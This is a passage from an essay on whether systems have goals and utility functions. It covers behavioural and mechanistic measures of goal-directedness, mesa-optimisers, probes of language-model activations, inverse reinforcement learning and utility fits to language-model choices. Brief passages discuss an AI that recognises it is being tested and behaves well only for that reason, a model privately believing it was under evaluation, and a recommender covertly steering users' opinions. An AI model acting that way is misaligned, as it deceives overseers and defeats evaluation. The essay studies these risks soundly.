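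A third objection concerns two mice that want the same piece of cheese. What each should do depends on what the other will do. Suppose one mouse sees its rival walk away from the cheese. The rival might be bluffing, or it might have a poor sense of smell. To decide, the first mouse has to consider what the rival expects it to do, and so on. The diagrams the measure relies on don't allow such loops. Game theorists have methods for these problems, but an observer who uses them has to assume either that the mice are cooperating or that they are competing, and the calculations grow very quickly with the number of possible decisions. People seem to manage by reasoning only two or three levels deep. An observer could set a similar limit, but that would be another assumption.

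Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any measurement shows only how well a system fits the observer's own model. They prefer to study how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic multi-agent simulations. They also write that people who look for intentional behaviour will of course find it. That goes too far, since the coin-tossing mouse scores 0 for cheese, and the object that ran in circles was classified as a device at odds of more than 200 million to one.

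### Does a frame of reference make the goal unreal?

Abel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about agency in general. They adopt an account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice the observer makes, and they call the set of choices a *reference frame*. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we can count as part of the person or the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. A thermostat that always responds to cold by switching on the heater is adaptive if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if adapting requires changing the rule it follows.

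This mostly states the view that a goal is justified when it predicts, rather than defeating it. To score a prediction, an observer has to choose what to predict, what information to use, and what alternative to compare it with. Once these are chosen, the score doesn't depend on the observer. Everyone who compares the first mouse's choices with the position of the cheese, for example, will get 0.19. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that Dennett's stance could supply a principle for choosing frames, which is to prefer those that predict or explain more.

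Speed also depends on a frame of reference. A passenger who walks forward at 5 kilometres an hour in a train doing 100 moves at 5 relative to the train and 105 relative to the track, and both figures are correct. But physicists know how to convert one into the other, whereas Abel and colleagues leave even a formal definition of their frames to later work. In simple cases we can explain why two frames disagree, as with the mouse that scores 0.19 by the cheese and 0.69 by the smell. Without a general rule for converting between frames, it makes little sense to say that one system is more goal-directed than another when different observers scored them using different variables.

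Observers can make anything look like a goal if they choose the variables after seeing the behaviour, so here too they need to choose them in advance.

The opposite mistake is harder to guard against. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a system may score low because nobody measured what it was pursuing. For example, if a recommender were steering its users' political opinions but its owners recorded only clicks and viewing times, they might see no reason in the scores to investigate.

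## The view that a goal must be found in the mechanism

An observer can measure the right variables and still attribute the wrong goal if the system never meets a situation that would expose the mistake. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (Scott Alexander, 2011) imagines a robot that rolls forward, scans the scene with a camera, and fires a laser at any area whose blue reading passes a threshold. Anyone who watched it for a while would conclude that its goal is to rid the world of blue objects.

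Then somebody puts the robot in a room with a grey projector that casts a hologram of a blue object. The robot ignores the projector and fires at the hologram every time it enters the room, although only destroying the projector would get rid of the blue. Next, somebody fits the camera with a lens that inverts colours. The robot doesn't resist, and from then on it shoots at yellow things.

Failing to achieve a goal doesn't show that a system lacks it. A person who hated blue might also shoot at the hologram, mistaking it for a solid object. Alexander rules out this kind of mistake by giving the robot a separate module with human-level intelligence and teaching the module how projectors work. The robot still fires its laser at the hologram, because the module has no influence over the program. If the module has watched the robot's behaviour and concluded that its purpose is to eliminate blue,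 the inverting lens will horrify it.

Alexander calls the robot a "behavior-executor", much as Tooby and Cosmides called organisms adaptation-executers. An observer could still attribute a goal to the robot by saying that it minimises whatever its current visual system registers as blue, except for holograms. Alexander dismisses this as overfitting. The only goal in the story belonged to the robot's builders, who may have wanted it to fight enemies in blue uniforms.

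This story supports the view that a system has a goal only if something inside it represents an outcome and uses that representation to select actions. The robot's threshold only registers the colour in front of the camera, so it represents no outcome. The module represents an outcome, a world without blue, but the robot doesn't use that representation to select actions. The view turns the mechanism claim about the thermostat into a condition for having a goal at all.

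However, the robot is not a counterexample to the predictive view. Its responses to the hologram and the lens are also behaviour to be predicted, and "it fires at whatever registers as blue" predicts them better than the supposed goal does. Dennett would therefore reject the goal too, but someone who had read the program could have done so before anyone tested the robot with a hologram.

### Dretske and Jonas on thermostats

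Fred Dretske denied that thermostats are agents. He accepted that the metal strip in a thermostat indicates the temperature and that its bending switches on the heater. But the strip controls the heater because an engineer, who cared what the strip indicated, connected them. Dretske thought that learning could make a system an agent. If a rat falls ill after eating something bitter and a bitter taste then makes it stop eating, the taste has gained control of the rat's behaviour because of what it indicated to the rat.

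In his criticism of cybernetics, Hans Jonas distinguished having a purpose from serving one, as a thermostat serves its owner's. He thought only a creature with needs could have purposes, and that a living thing has needs because it dies if it stops exchanging matter with its surroundings. A machine that learned from experience might meet Dretske's condition, but it would not meet Jonas's unless it also had needs of its own.

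### Search over an objective

Neural networks get their workings from training instead of from a programmer, so AI researchers needed a test for whether a network is an optimiser. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective function it explicitly represents. Whether a system is an optimiser therefore depends on the algorithm it runs, not on how it behaves. The bottle cap that Filan used against behavioural definitions is not an optimiser by this definition, because its designer did all the searching.

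A thermostat could meet this requirement if someone rebuilt it to predict the results of its actions. Suppose the room is at 19.5 degrees, and the new device predicts that half an hour with the heater on would bring it to 20.5, and half an hour with the heater off would bring it to 18.5. It calculates how far each prediction is from 20, gets 0.5 and 1.5, and switches the heater on. If someone replaces the heater with an air conditioner and updates the device's predictions, it will stop switching the machine on in a cold room. An ordinary thermostat makes no predictions, so it would keep switching the air conditioner on.

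The training algorithm searches for network weights that do well on the *base objective*, which the engineers choose. If the resulting network also runs a search, Hubinger and colleagues call it a *mesa-optimiser* and call the objective it uses in that search its *mesa-objective*. Nobody writes the mesa-objective, which is just one that produced good results in training. The *behavioural objective* is the one an observer would infer from the network's behaviour. A brick has no mesa-objective, but as Hubinger and colleagues point out, even a brick arguably has a behavioural objective, since the recipe for post hoc utility functions works on anything.

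A system can meet this definition but not Dretske's condition, or the reverse. A chess program that compares possible moves is an optimiser even if programmers wrote every line of it, but it fails Dretske's condition, since its internal states control its moves only because the programmers arranged it that way. The rat's aversion to bitter food meets Dretske's condition but involves no search.

Search also doesn't guarantee results. When its steps were too large, the square-root program was still searching, but it alternated between two wrong answers. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a system that searches will pursue a coherent objective, but they acknowledge that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for this.

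It is also unclear how often trained networks contain such searches. Designers have built a search into some networks, and others have learned optimisation algorithms during training. But *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) cites evidence that one common type of deep network behaves like a collection of short, fairly independent paths, which would leave little room for a long search. That evidence concerns a single pass through the network. A language model that writes out its reasoning makes another pass for every word or part of a word, so it could spread a search over thousands of passes.

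### A classifier trained on activations

Xu and Rivera tried to train a classifier that recognises goal-directed systems. They compared policies that are nearly optimal for a *sparse* reward, which only a few states provide, with policies that are nearly optimal for a *dense* reward, spread over every state. A system usually has to plan further ahead to collect a sparse reward, so they count the sparse-reward policies as more goal-directed. If the classifier gives a probability p that a policy is of the sparse kind, the policy's score is p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 gives a score of 4.

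The first experiment used 10,000 artificial worlds, each with ten states and four possible actions. Half of the policies were optimal for some reward and half were random. The feature that best distinguished them was how often a policy stayed in the same state, which optimal policies did less. The classifiers could not tell sparse rewards from dense ones in these worlds.

Xu and Rivera trained a classifier on the *activations* of language models, the numbers that a network computes at each layer as it runs. They first further trained LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on school mathematics problems. A dense version learned from its errors on every token (a word or part of a word), and a sparse version learned from its error on a single random token per text. The classifier learned to distinguish the two versions, and Xu and Rivera then tested it on models trained on a different set of mathematics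 problems. It rated models that had learned from one token as the most likely to be sparse, followed by those that had learned from ten, and then those that had learned from all of them. Its accuracy was above 70% for the dense models.

The classifier worked on models trained on new problems, so it evidently detected something real, but that may not have been goal-directedness. A sparse reward in an artificial world makes planning worthwhile, whereas grading one random token does not. Averaged over many texts, the error on a random token equals the average error over all tokens. Both versions of LLaMA were therefore learning the same task, one from noisier corrections, and the classifier may have detected the noise. Xu and Rivera warn that the classifier may have picked up side effects of the training process.

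An experiment with a simulated taxi gives more reason for doubt. Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 of the taxi's choices so that it got stuck in loops. This should have made it less goal-directed, but their classifiers rated it roughly as goal-directed as before.

### A language model's map of a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* examines the more specific question of whether a model's actions make sense given what it internally represents. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, had to move one step at a time to a goal square in grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15. The model could see the whole grid as text.

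The model's behaviour mostly fitted the goal. Rotating or reflecting the grids did not significantly change its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

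The researchers trained *probes*, small networks that predict some fact from a larger network's activations. One probe identified the contents of each square with about 70% accuracy, and its predicted positions for the model and the goal were off by less than two squares on average. The researchers then treated the decoded map as the model's belief about the grid and checked whether each move was optimal on that map.

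| Grid size | Moves optimal on the real grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Wrong moves that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 by 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 by 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 by 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 by 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 58% of the wrong moves would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate. The researchers conclude that many of the model's failures come from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. That is plausible, but some of the agreement must be luck. When the goal is up and to the right in an open grid, two of the four moves are optimal, so a wrong move will sometimes be optimal on a slightly inaccurate map by chance. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did, at 87% on average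 against 83%. If the model acted on exactly the decoded map, that map should have predicted its moves better than the real grid did.

Another probe tested for a plan by predicting the model's moves. Before the model wrote out its reasoning, the probe predicted the next move correctly 42% of the time and all of the next five moves 7% of the time, compared with 25% and 0.1% for guessing. After the reasoning, its accuracy on the next move rose to 66%. The internal map became harder to read as the next move became easier to predict, so the model may have been shifting from describing the grid to choosing an action.

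The mechanism view also requires the representation to select the actions, and the evidence for this is weak. The researchers copied activations from runs in which they had moved the goal or the model's starting square. Copying a single layer at the places where the probes had read the map had no effect on the model's choices. They changed only when the researchers copied every layer at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it gives its move. But copying every layer where the model reads the grid is nearly the same as showing it a different grid, and copying every layer just before the move is close to copying the finished decision.

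Even if the map did steer the model, it would be a belief about where the goal square is. The probe locates walls in the same way, though less accurately, and nobody concludes from this that the model wants to reach them.

### What a probe inherits from its makers

Rajcic and Søgaard extend their criticism of behavioural measures to measures like these. Someone who trains a probe for goal-directedness doesn't have to define it, but must choose examples of systems that have it and hope the probe learns what they have in common. Without exact criteria, nobody can check how well it has learned this. In Xu and Rivera's experiment, the probe's criterion for a goal came entirely from the decision to label one kind of training sparse and the other dense.

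They add that different mechanisms can produce the same goal-directed behaviour, so a probe that detects a goal in one system may miss it in another. A goal may also depend on facts outside the system. A mouse that has learned to look for cheese may represent only something yellow, in which case even a perfect reading of its brain would not show that it is looking for cheese.

To test the first of these points, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They trained probes to identify a network's task from its weights. The probes did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly.

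This conclusion is too strong. Many sets of weights can perform the same task. For example, multiplying a number by 2 and then by 3 has the same effect as multiplying it by −3 and then by −2. A probe that reads only the weights may not detect this equivalence, although anyone could identify the task by running the network on a few inputs. The experiment also provides little evidence about probes that read activations, which show what a network does with a particular input.

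The point about labelled examples is harder to answer. Researchers can check a probe for a square's location against the grid, but they have no agreed list of systems with goals for checking a probe for goals.

### How much researchers can read

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of the company's AI models, long aimed to explain neural networks completely. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the team had shifted its focus to work likely to improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that models now do more of their thinking without writing it down, so their written reasoning reveals less about how they think. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team was making a similar move away from complete reverse-engineering.

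*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer method, which translates activations into ordinary language. The method trains two copies of a language model together. The first describes an activation in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. A better reconstruction implies that the description captured more of the activation. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the method revealed cases in which the model believed that it was being tested but didn't mention this in its output.

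This partly avoids Rajcic and Søgaard's objection, because nobody has to supply labelled examples of goals. But training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions, so the two copies could come to use words in ways that a human reader would misunderstand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings by independent methods. Anthropic uses tools of this kind to monitor its models, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence against misbehaviour.

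Some researchers are more hopeful about complete explanations. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata disputes the common belief that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, and proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons even in very large models. If this is right, goals will be easier to look for. But finding a neuron that responds to keys doesn't show whether the model is trying to collect them. To find a utility function, researchers would have to show how a model ranks outcomes and that changing the ranking changes how the model behaves.

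### Where the inside view and the predictive view disagree

A commenter on Alexander's essay proposed a second robot that behaves exactly like the first. This second robot models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, assigns negative utility to blue ones, and always predicts that shooting a blue cell will change its colour. It therefore fires at the hologram every time. Maximum entropy goal-directedness depends only on behaviour, so it gives both robots the same score. If a goal must be found in the mechanism, however, only the second robot has one.

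An engineer would have good reason to care about the difference, because correcting the second robot's predictions about lasers, holograms and projectors would make it shoot the projector. Teaching the first robot the same facts would change nothing. Yet even someone who had the second robot's complete program might not be able to tell what its goal is. One reader thought it could satisfy its utility function equally well by altering its camera to see less blue. Another thought its goal was to have fewer blue cells in the world as its current model represents it, which altering the camera might not achieve.

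Rajcic and Søgaard describe a study that found cells in mouse brains that track an animal's progress through a task. They take it to show that a mouse can reach a goal without explicitly representing it. An observer who predicts that the mouse will reach its reward is usually right, so the predictive view attributes that goal to the mouse. A strict version of the inside view would rule it out, which seems a good reason to accept looser kinds of representation.

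The disagreement matters most when the available behaviour fits two goals equally well. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an AI that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Its goal might be to reach doors or to reach red things. Both goals predict its behaviour in training perfectly, so an observer who judges by those predictions has no reason to prefer either. On the inside view, the AI may already have one goal and not the other.

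In this case, a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors would settle the question. But a more capable system might recognise that it was being tested and go to the doors only for that reason. Every test would then support the wrong goal, and only examining the system's internal states could reveal the mistake before the system was used.

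## Whether a utility function can be recovered from behaviour

Researchers can look inside an AI system, but with people and animals they mostly have to infer any utility function from behaviour, as economists do when they infer a shopper's tastes from her purchases. AI researchers call this *inverse reinforcement learning*. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which produces a policy from a reward function, by starting with a policy and looking for a reward function that it would maximise. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its first formal treatment in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They hoped it would help machines learn skills from demonstrations and help scientists find out what natural systems optimise.

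### Too many rewards fit

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that a constant reward fits any behaviour. Like a utility function that rates all states equally, it makes no action better than any other. Ng and Russell proposed choosing, from the functions that fit, one that makes the observed policy outperform the alternatives by as much as possible. This rule of thumb excludes constant rewards, but it would assign someone who slightly prefers tea to coffee as strong a preference as the method allows.

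Later methods usually assume that people choose noisily, like MacDermott and colleagues' mice. Say that Maya chooses tea over coffee on 80% of mornings. For two options, the formula for noisy choice becomes

chance of tea = 1 / (1 + e^(−βd))

where d is how much more utility tea has than coffee, and β is how decisively Maya acts on the difference. The chance is 0.8 when e^(βd) is 4, so βd is about 1.39. The gap could be 1.39 with a decisiveness of 1, or 13.9 with a decisiveness of 0.1. Maya may love tea and choose carelessly, or barely care and choose with great precision. Watching her for more mornings would give a better estimate of the 80%, but it would never separate the two factors.

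Gaps can still be compared. If Maya also chooses tea over water 94% of the time, the odds are 16 to 1 and the product is 2.77. The gap between tea and water is then twice the gap between tea and coffee, provided she is equally decisive in both choices. If Maya never made mistakes, her choices would show only that she ranks tea first. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, conclude that noisy comparisons can be more informative than perfect ones, but only if the noise has exactly the assumed form.

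Not knowing the scale is often harmless. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an observer who assumes the wrong β will still rank every policy correctly. The scale would matter for comparing Maya's preferences with a housemate's, but choices between lotteries don't allow that comparison either.

### Rewards now and rewards later

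When one choice leads to another, an action can be attractive for its immediate reward or for where it leads, so behaviour alone doesn't determine the rewards. Cao and colleagues show how much remains undetermined. In a world with 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 rewards to find, one for each action in each state. The policy supplies only three independent probabilities for each state, or 30 numbers, because the four probabilities must add up to 1. The other 10 numbers are free, and an observer can set them by choosing a value for each state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) emphasises that this ambiguity comes from the model, so a better statistical method wouldn't remove it.

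Skalse and Abate find that this ambiguity, too, is harmless as long as the environment stays the same and the observer's model of the chooser is right. It can cause large errors when the environment changes. Suppose Maya will pay up to £5 for a scratch card that is equally likely to win a toy or a mug. She might value the toy at £10 and the mug at nothing, or the reverse, or both at £5. If the maker raises the chance of a toy to 90%, the card is worth £9, £1 or £5 to her, respectively.

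Even a slight change in the odds can determine whether the card is worth having. A toy worth £1,005 and a mug worth minus £995 also average £5, but if the chance of a toy falls from 50% to 49%, the card is worth minus £15. Skalse and Abate prove that no guarantee holds after even a small change in how the environment works. Their result covers the worst case, and an observer could reasonably rule out a mug worth minus £995. But that would be an assumption about Maya, because her behaviour with the original card is consistent with those values.

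Observing Maya under both sets of odds solves the problem. If she pays £5 at 50% and £9 at 90%, the toy must be worth £10 and the mug nothing. The attribution can also be tested, because she should pay only £1 when the chance of a toy is 10%. If she pays £4, no pair of values fits all three payments. Cao and colleagues prove a related result for longer chains of choices. If the reward stays the same and the chooser follows the formula with a known β, observing the choices made in two sufficiently different environments either determines the reward up to an added constant or shows that no reward fits. Observing choices under two different rates of discounting the future can do the same.

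The environments have to vary the relevant features independently. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous if the available routes never separate the features that matter. In Hubinger and colleagues' mazes, for example, every door is red, so more runs would not show whether the agent is seeking doors or red objects.

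### When the planner is unknown too

So far the observer has known how the chooser turns rewards into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) calls this rule the *planner* and considers the case where the observer must infer it too. For example, the observer might see Tom eat cake whenever there is some in the kitchen.

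| What Tom wants | How he plans | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|
| To eat cake | Rationally | Buy cake |
| Not to eat cake | Anti-rationally, always choosing what he likes least | Throw the cake away |
| Nothing | He simply eats cake when it is there | Nothing |
| To lose weight | Rationally, except when food is in sight | Hide the cake |

Watching Tom in other situations may provide evidence that he is a weak-willed dieter rather than a cake lover, for example if he walks home the long way to avoid a bakery. But it can never distinguish a rational planner with reward R from an anti-rational planner with reward −R. The anti-rational planner picks whatever scores lowest under −R, which is whatever scores highest under R, so the two make the same choice in every environment. Any reward function is compatible with Tom's behaviour, because a planner could ignore the reward and do what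 Tom does.

Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and argue that this doesn't pick out the right pair:

1. Every pair that fits contains Tom's whole policy, because anyone can apply the planner to the reward and read off his actions. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
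2. The pair in which Tom wants nothing consists of his policy and a few extra lines of code, so it is close to the simplest possible. The same is true of the post hoc function that rewards whatever he does.
3. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward takes only a few more lines, so the anti-rational version of the correct pair is about as simple as the correct pair.
4. The pair that people would consider reasonable has to specify which of Tom's actions are mistakes and how serious they are, which probably makes it more complex than the others.

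The last step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples of how intricate human biases are. For instance, seeing an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. But the problem with the signs doesn't depend on the conjecture, and the difference in length is small in any reasonable programming language.

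This does little harm to prediction, since all the pairs that fit Tom's policy predict the same actions, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to help him. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that whatever policy an assistant adopts, its loss will be at least half the largest possible loss under some reward function consistent with Tom's behaviour.

People constantly judge each other's aims and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions* (beliefs about what is worth wanting and what counts as reasonable behaviour) that they cannot have derived from observation alone.

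The theorems that derive utilities from preferences need a similar assumption. Elliott points out in *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents* that these theorems make utilities unique only relative to a decision rule the theorist chooses. If a woman is indifferent between £50 and a coin toss for £120, expected utility theory implies that £50 is worth half as much to her as £120, so extra money matters less to her the more she has. The philosopher Lara Buchak has proposed a rule that also accounts for attitudes to risk. Under this rule, if the woman treats a one-half chance of the better outcome as if it were five-twelfths, every pound could be worth the same to her. Elliott's own theorem covers people who often reason badly, but it still assumes that they maximise expected utility for a limited class of gambles.

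### Assumptions that narrow the choice

One remedy is to build known human limitations into the planner. Skalse and Abate mention a traveller who takes a slow direct train instead of a faster route with connections. Suppose the direct train takes 60 minutes and the other route takes 50. An observer who assumes she executes her plans perfectly will conclude that she dislikes changing trains. But if she misses the connection 40% of the time and then loses half an hour, the other route takes 62 minutes on average, and she may care only about arriving early.

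Small errors in the assumed planner can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate prove this for mistakes about the discount rate and about how actions lead to results. Suppose a student is just willing to give up an evening out for a holiday in a year's time. If each day's delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.99, the holiday must be worth about 39 evenings out to him. If the figure is 0.98, it must be worth about 1,600. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that under a wrong model of behaviour, the fitted reward remains well defined but need not be the agent's own.

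Researchers can also study the planner separately in tasks where they already know the reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites work that estimated people's driving skill by assuming that they didn't want to hit obstacles. If that assumption is right, a driver who steers around obstacles is evidently not anti-rational. To use this result when they don't know her goals, the researchers have to assume that she plans in the same way. Known rewards can also help researchers infer beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses a server whose reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing. Knowing this makes it easier to work out what the server believes about the effects of each choice.

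Other recent work relaxes the assumption that the observed agent is an expert. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) combines several imperfect demonstrators. Each can rule out some reward functions, given a declared limit on how far they fall short of the best policy, but a limit that is too strict may rule out the true reward function. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still learning a task, whose early mistakes are weak evidence of their aims. The paper proves guarantees for some methods and shows that no guarantee is possible in other cases.

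We could instead ask people what they want. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) considers two situations that would leave exactly the same record of a person's life but call for different actions. Any method that uses only the record will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two, however long the record is. A reliable statement from the person can show which situation is the real one, and so can an experiment that makes the two look different. But speaking is also behaviour, so calling the statement reliable is another assumption about the planner. If Tom always did the opposite of what he wanted, he might also say the opposite of what he meant. More realistically, people's reports of their own values change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

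### Do people have utility functions to recover?

All these methods assume that there is a utility function to recover. In *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, Kaj Sotala accepts that an enormously complicated utility function could in principle model a person's preferences, but doubts that it is the most useful model. He prefers *decision field theory*, a psychological theory in which people's attention moves between the possible consequences of their options. Support for each option builds up as they think, and they act when support for one option passes a threshold.

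In Sotala's example, option A gains 200 if one event happens and loses 200 if another does, while option B loses 500 in the first event and gains 500 in the second. Someone who gives 60% of their attention to the first event will score A at 40 and B at −100. If they give it 40%, A scores −40 and B scores 100, so their choice reverses even though the payoffs and the odds are the same. The theory also predicts that people in a hurry will tend to stick with what they have, and that as the time to commit approaches, the weight of possible losses grows faster than that of possible gains. That could explain why someone books a parachute jump months ahead and then refuses to leave the plane.

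A commenter replied that a model has to predict better than its rivals, and that simple economic models predict well, for example that people buy less when a price rises. Sotala agreed that treating people as if they had utility functions is sometimes useful, and said he should have mentioned this in the post. But the example is weak evidence for utility functions, because even shoppers who spent a fixed budget at random would buy less of a product when its price rose.

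Decision field theory is also more compatible with utility functions than Sotala's title suggests. In the version he describes, the payoffs are fixed but people act on them inconsistently, so it is mainly a theory of the planner. An observer who knew how someone's attention moves could correct for it and recover the payoffs. His more serious objection is that the payoffs themselves change, since people don't always value the same outcome equally. One utility function may then fit a person today and another next month, with no fact about which is the person's own.

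Choices can also give a misleading utility function when a person has no preference between some options because they can't compare them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) warns that researchers often force people to make such choices. Nadia, who could not compare teaching with a job on a research ship, might toss a coin if a survey made her choose. She would then choose the ship half the time whether teaching paid £40,000 or £41,000. The formula that fitted Maya would give the ship job and both teaching jobs the same utility, although Nadia always prefers the higher teaching salary.

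### Asking a language model what a person would pay

Some recent software takes a description of someone's preferences, asks a language model how much that person would pay for various things, and fits a utility function to the answers. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether any utility function can fit such answers. The test concerns the model's estimates of another person's preferences, not the model's own preferences.

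Researchers asked a model the most that a person would pay for an item, and how much one offer's price would have to change to make the person indifferent between it and another offer. The answers have to agree if they come from one utility function. For example, suppose the model answers that a traveller would pay at most $300 for one hotel room and $400 for another, and both cost $250. It should then answer that the price of the second room could rise by $100 before she stopped preferring it. If it answers $60 instead, no pair of values for the rooms fits all three answers.

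Ford and colleagues asked each of six models 300 such questions about flights, apartments and hotels, 15 times each. They assumed only that an offer's utility is the item's value minus its price, and let each item have any value. They divided the questions into nine groups by topic and by the person described. For five models, no such utility function fitted any of the nine groups. For the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, none fitted four of the groups. This doesn't show that Qwen is the most consistent, because its best-fitting function for hotels had the largest error of any model's, and its answers probably varied so much that inconsistency was hard to distinguish from noise.

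With the best-fitting function, the typical error was 1.6% to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, which may be tolerable to users of such software, but 19% to 45% for hotels. Answers to the two kinds of question differed clearly in 20 to 42 of the 48 pairs of offers, depending on the model, and clearly favoured opposite offers in one to six pairs.

Unlike Maya's behaviour, which fitted too many utility functions, the models' answers fitted none, because Ford and colleagues decided in advance what the function could depend on. But they used no human data, and people also give inconsistent answers about what they would pay. The study therefore can't show whether the models are less consistent than the people they stand in for, or which of the models' answers is closer to what the person wants.

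### What would make an inference correct

Whether an observer has recovered Tom's utility function depends on what the observer thinks a utility function is. On the attractor view, any function that rises as Tom approaches the cake will do, so the missing scale doesn't matter, but there is no single right answer. On the view that systems prefer the states they keep to, the observer needs a long record of Tom in stable conditions but doesn't need a theory of his planner. If Tom usually ends the evening full of cake, this view says he prefers that state, even if he regrets it.

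Those who argue from coherence need a utility function that reproduces all of an agent's choices, including choices between gambles. Those choices can then determine the function up to scale and shift. If the agent's preferences are circular or have gaps, no such function exists. Critics who point out that every behaviour fits some utility function would add that the observer must decide what the function can depend on before looking at the choices.

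On Dennett's view, a planner and reward are correct if they predict what Tom does in situations that the observer didn't use to fit them. Pairs that always make the same predictions are therefore equally good. But Dennett's stance starts by asking what a system ought to do given its beliefs and desires. This is what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, and it excludes the anti-rational Tom.

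If a goal has to be part of the mechanism, the inferred function must match something Tom's brain uses to select his actions, and his behaviour is only evidence of it. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof concerns behaviour, so it doesn't rule out using a brain scan to distinguish a Tom who pictures the cake and goes looking for it from one who eats by reflex. The plus and minus signs of any values found in the brain would still need interpreting. A program that picks the option with the lowest cost makes the same choices as one that multiplies each cost by −1 and picks the highest result, and the numbers alone don't show whether they measure something good or bad.

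Skalse and Abate observe that a machine can copy a skill successfully even if the reward it infers isn't what the demonstrator had in mind, but a machine trying to learn what a person wants must infer the reward correctly. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) goes further and questions whether preferences adequately represent values. For example, Tom may want cake every evening, choose it freely, and still believe he would be better off if nobody bought him any.

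## Whether language models choose as if they had utility functions

Researchers can ask a language model thousands of questions and start it afresh each time, which nobody could do with Tom. This lets them test directly whether one utility function fits its choices. A function fitted to a model's answers usually predicts its answers to similar questions, but often fails when researchers change the options, the stakes or the setting.

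### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid hitting the Earth. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked each model which state of the world it would prefer. The model had to answer "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options.

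Models don't always give the same answer twice, so Mazeika and colleagues used a *random utility model*. It gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², as if the utility wobbled around its average whenever the model considered it. Then

chance of choosing x over y = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ converts the gap into a probability using the bell curve. If a kayak has an average utility of 1, a horse has 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose the kayak 84% of the time.

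This is a real test, unlike the recipe that fits any behaviour. The researchers fixed the outcomes in advance, and 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs. Two numbers per outcome can't reproduce every possible pattern of answers to that many questions. The fitted function also had to predict answers the researchers had held back.

Fitted utility functions predicted the choices of larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle, whereas choosing at random would produce cycles in a quarter of triples. Larger models also valued lotteries closer to the average utility of their prizes. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have acquired value systems, which become more coherent with scale. We would expect this from the argument from waste. However, the models they tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several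 generations old.

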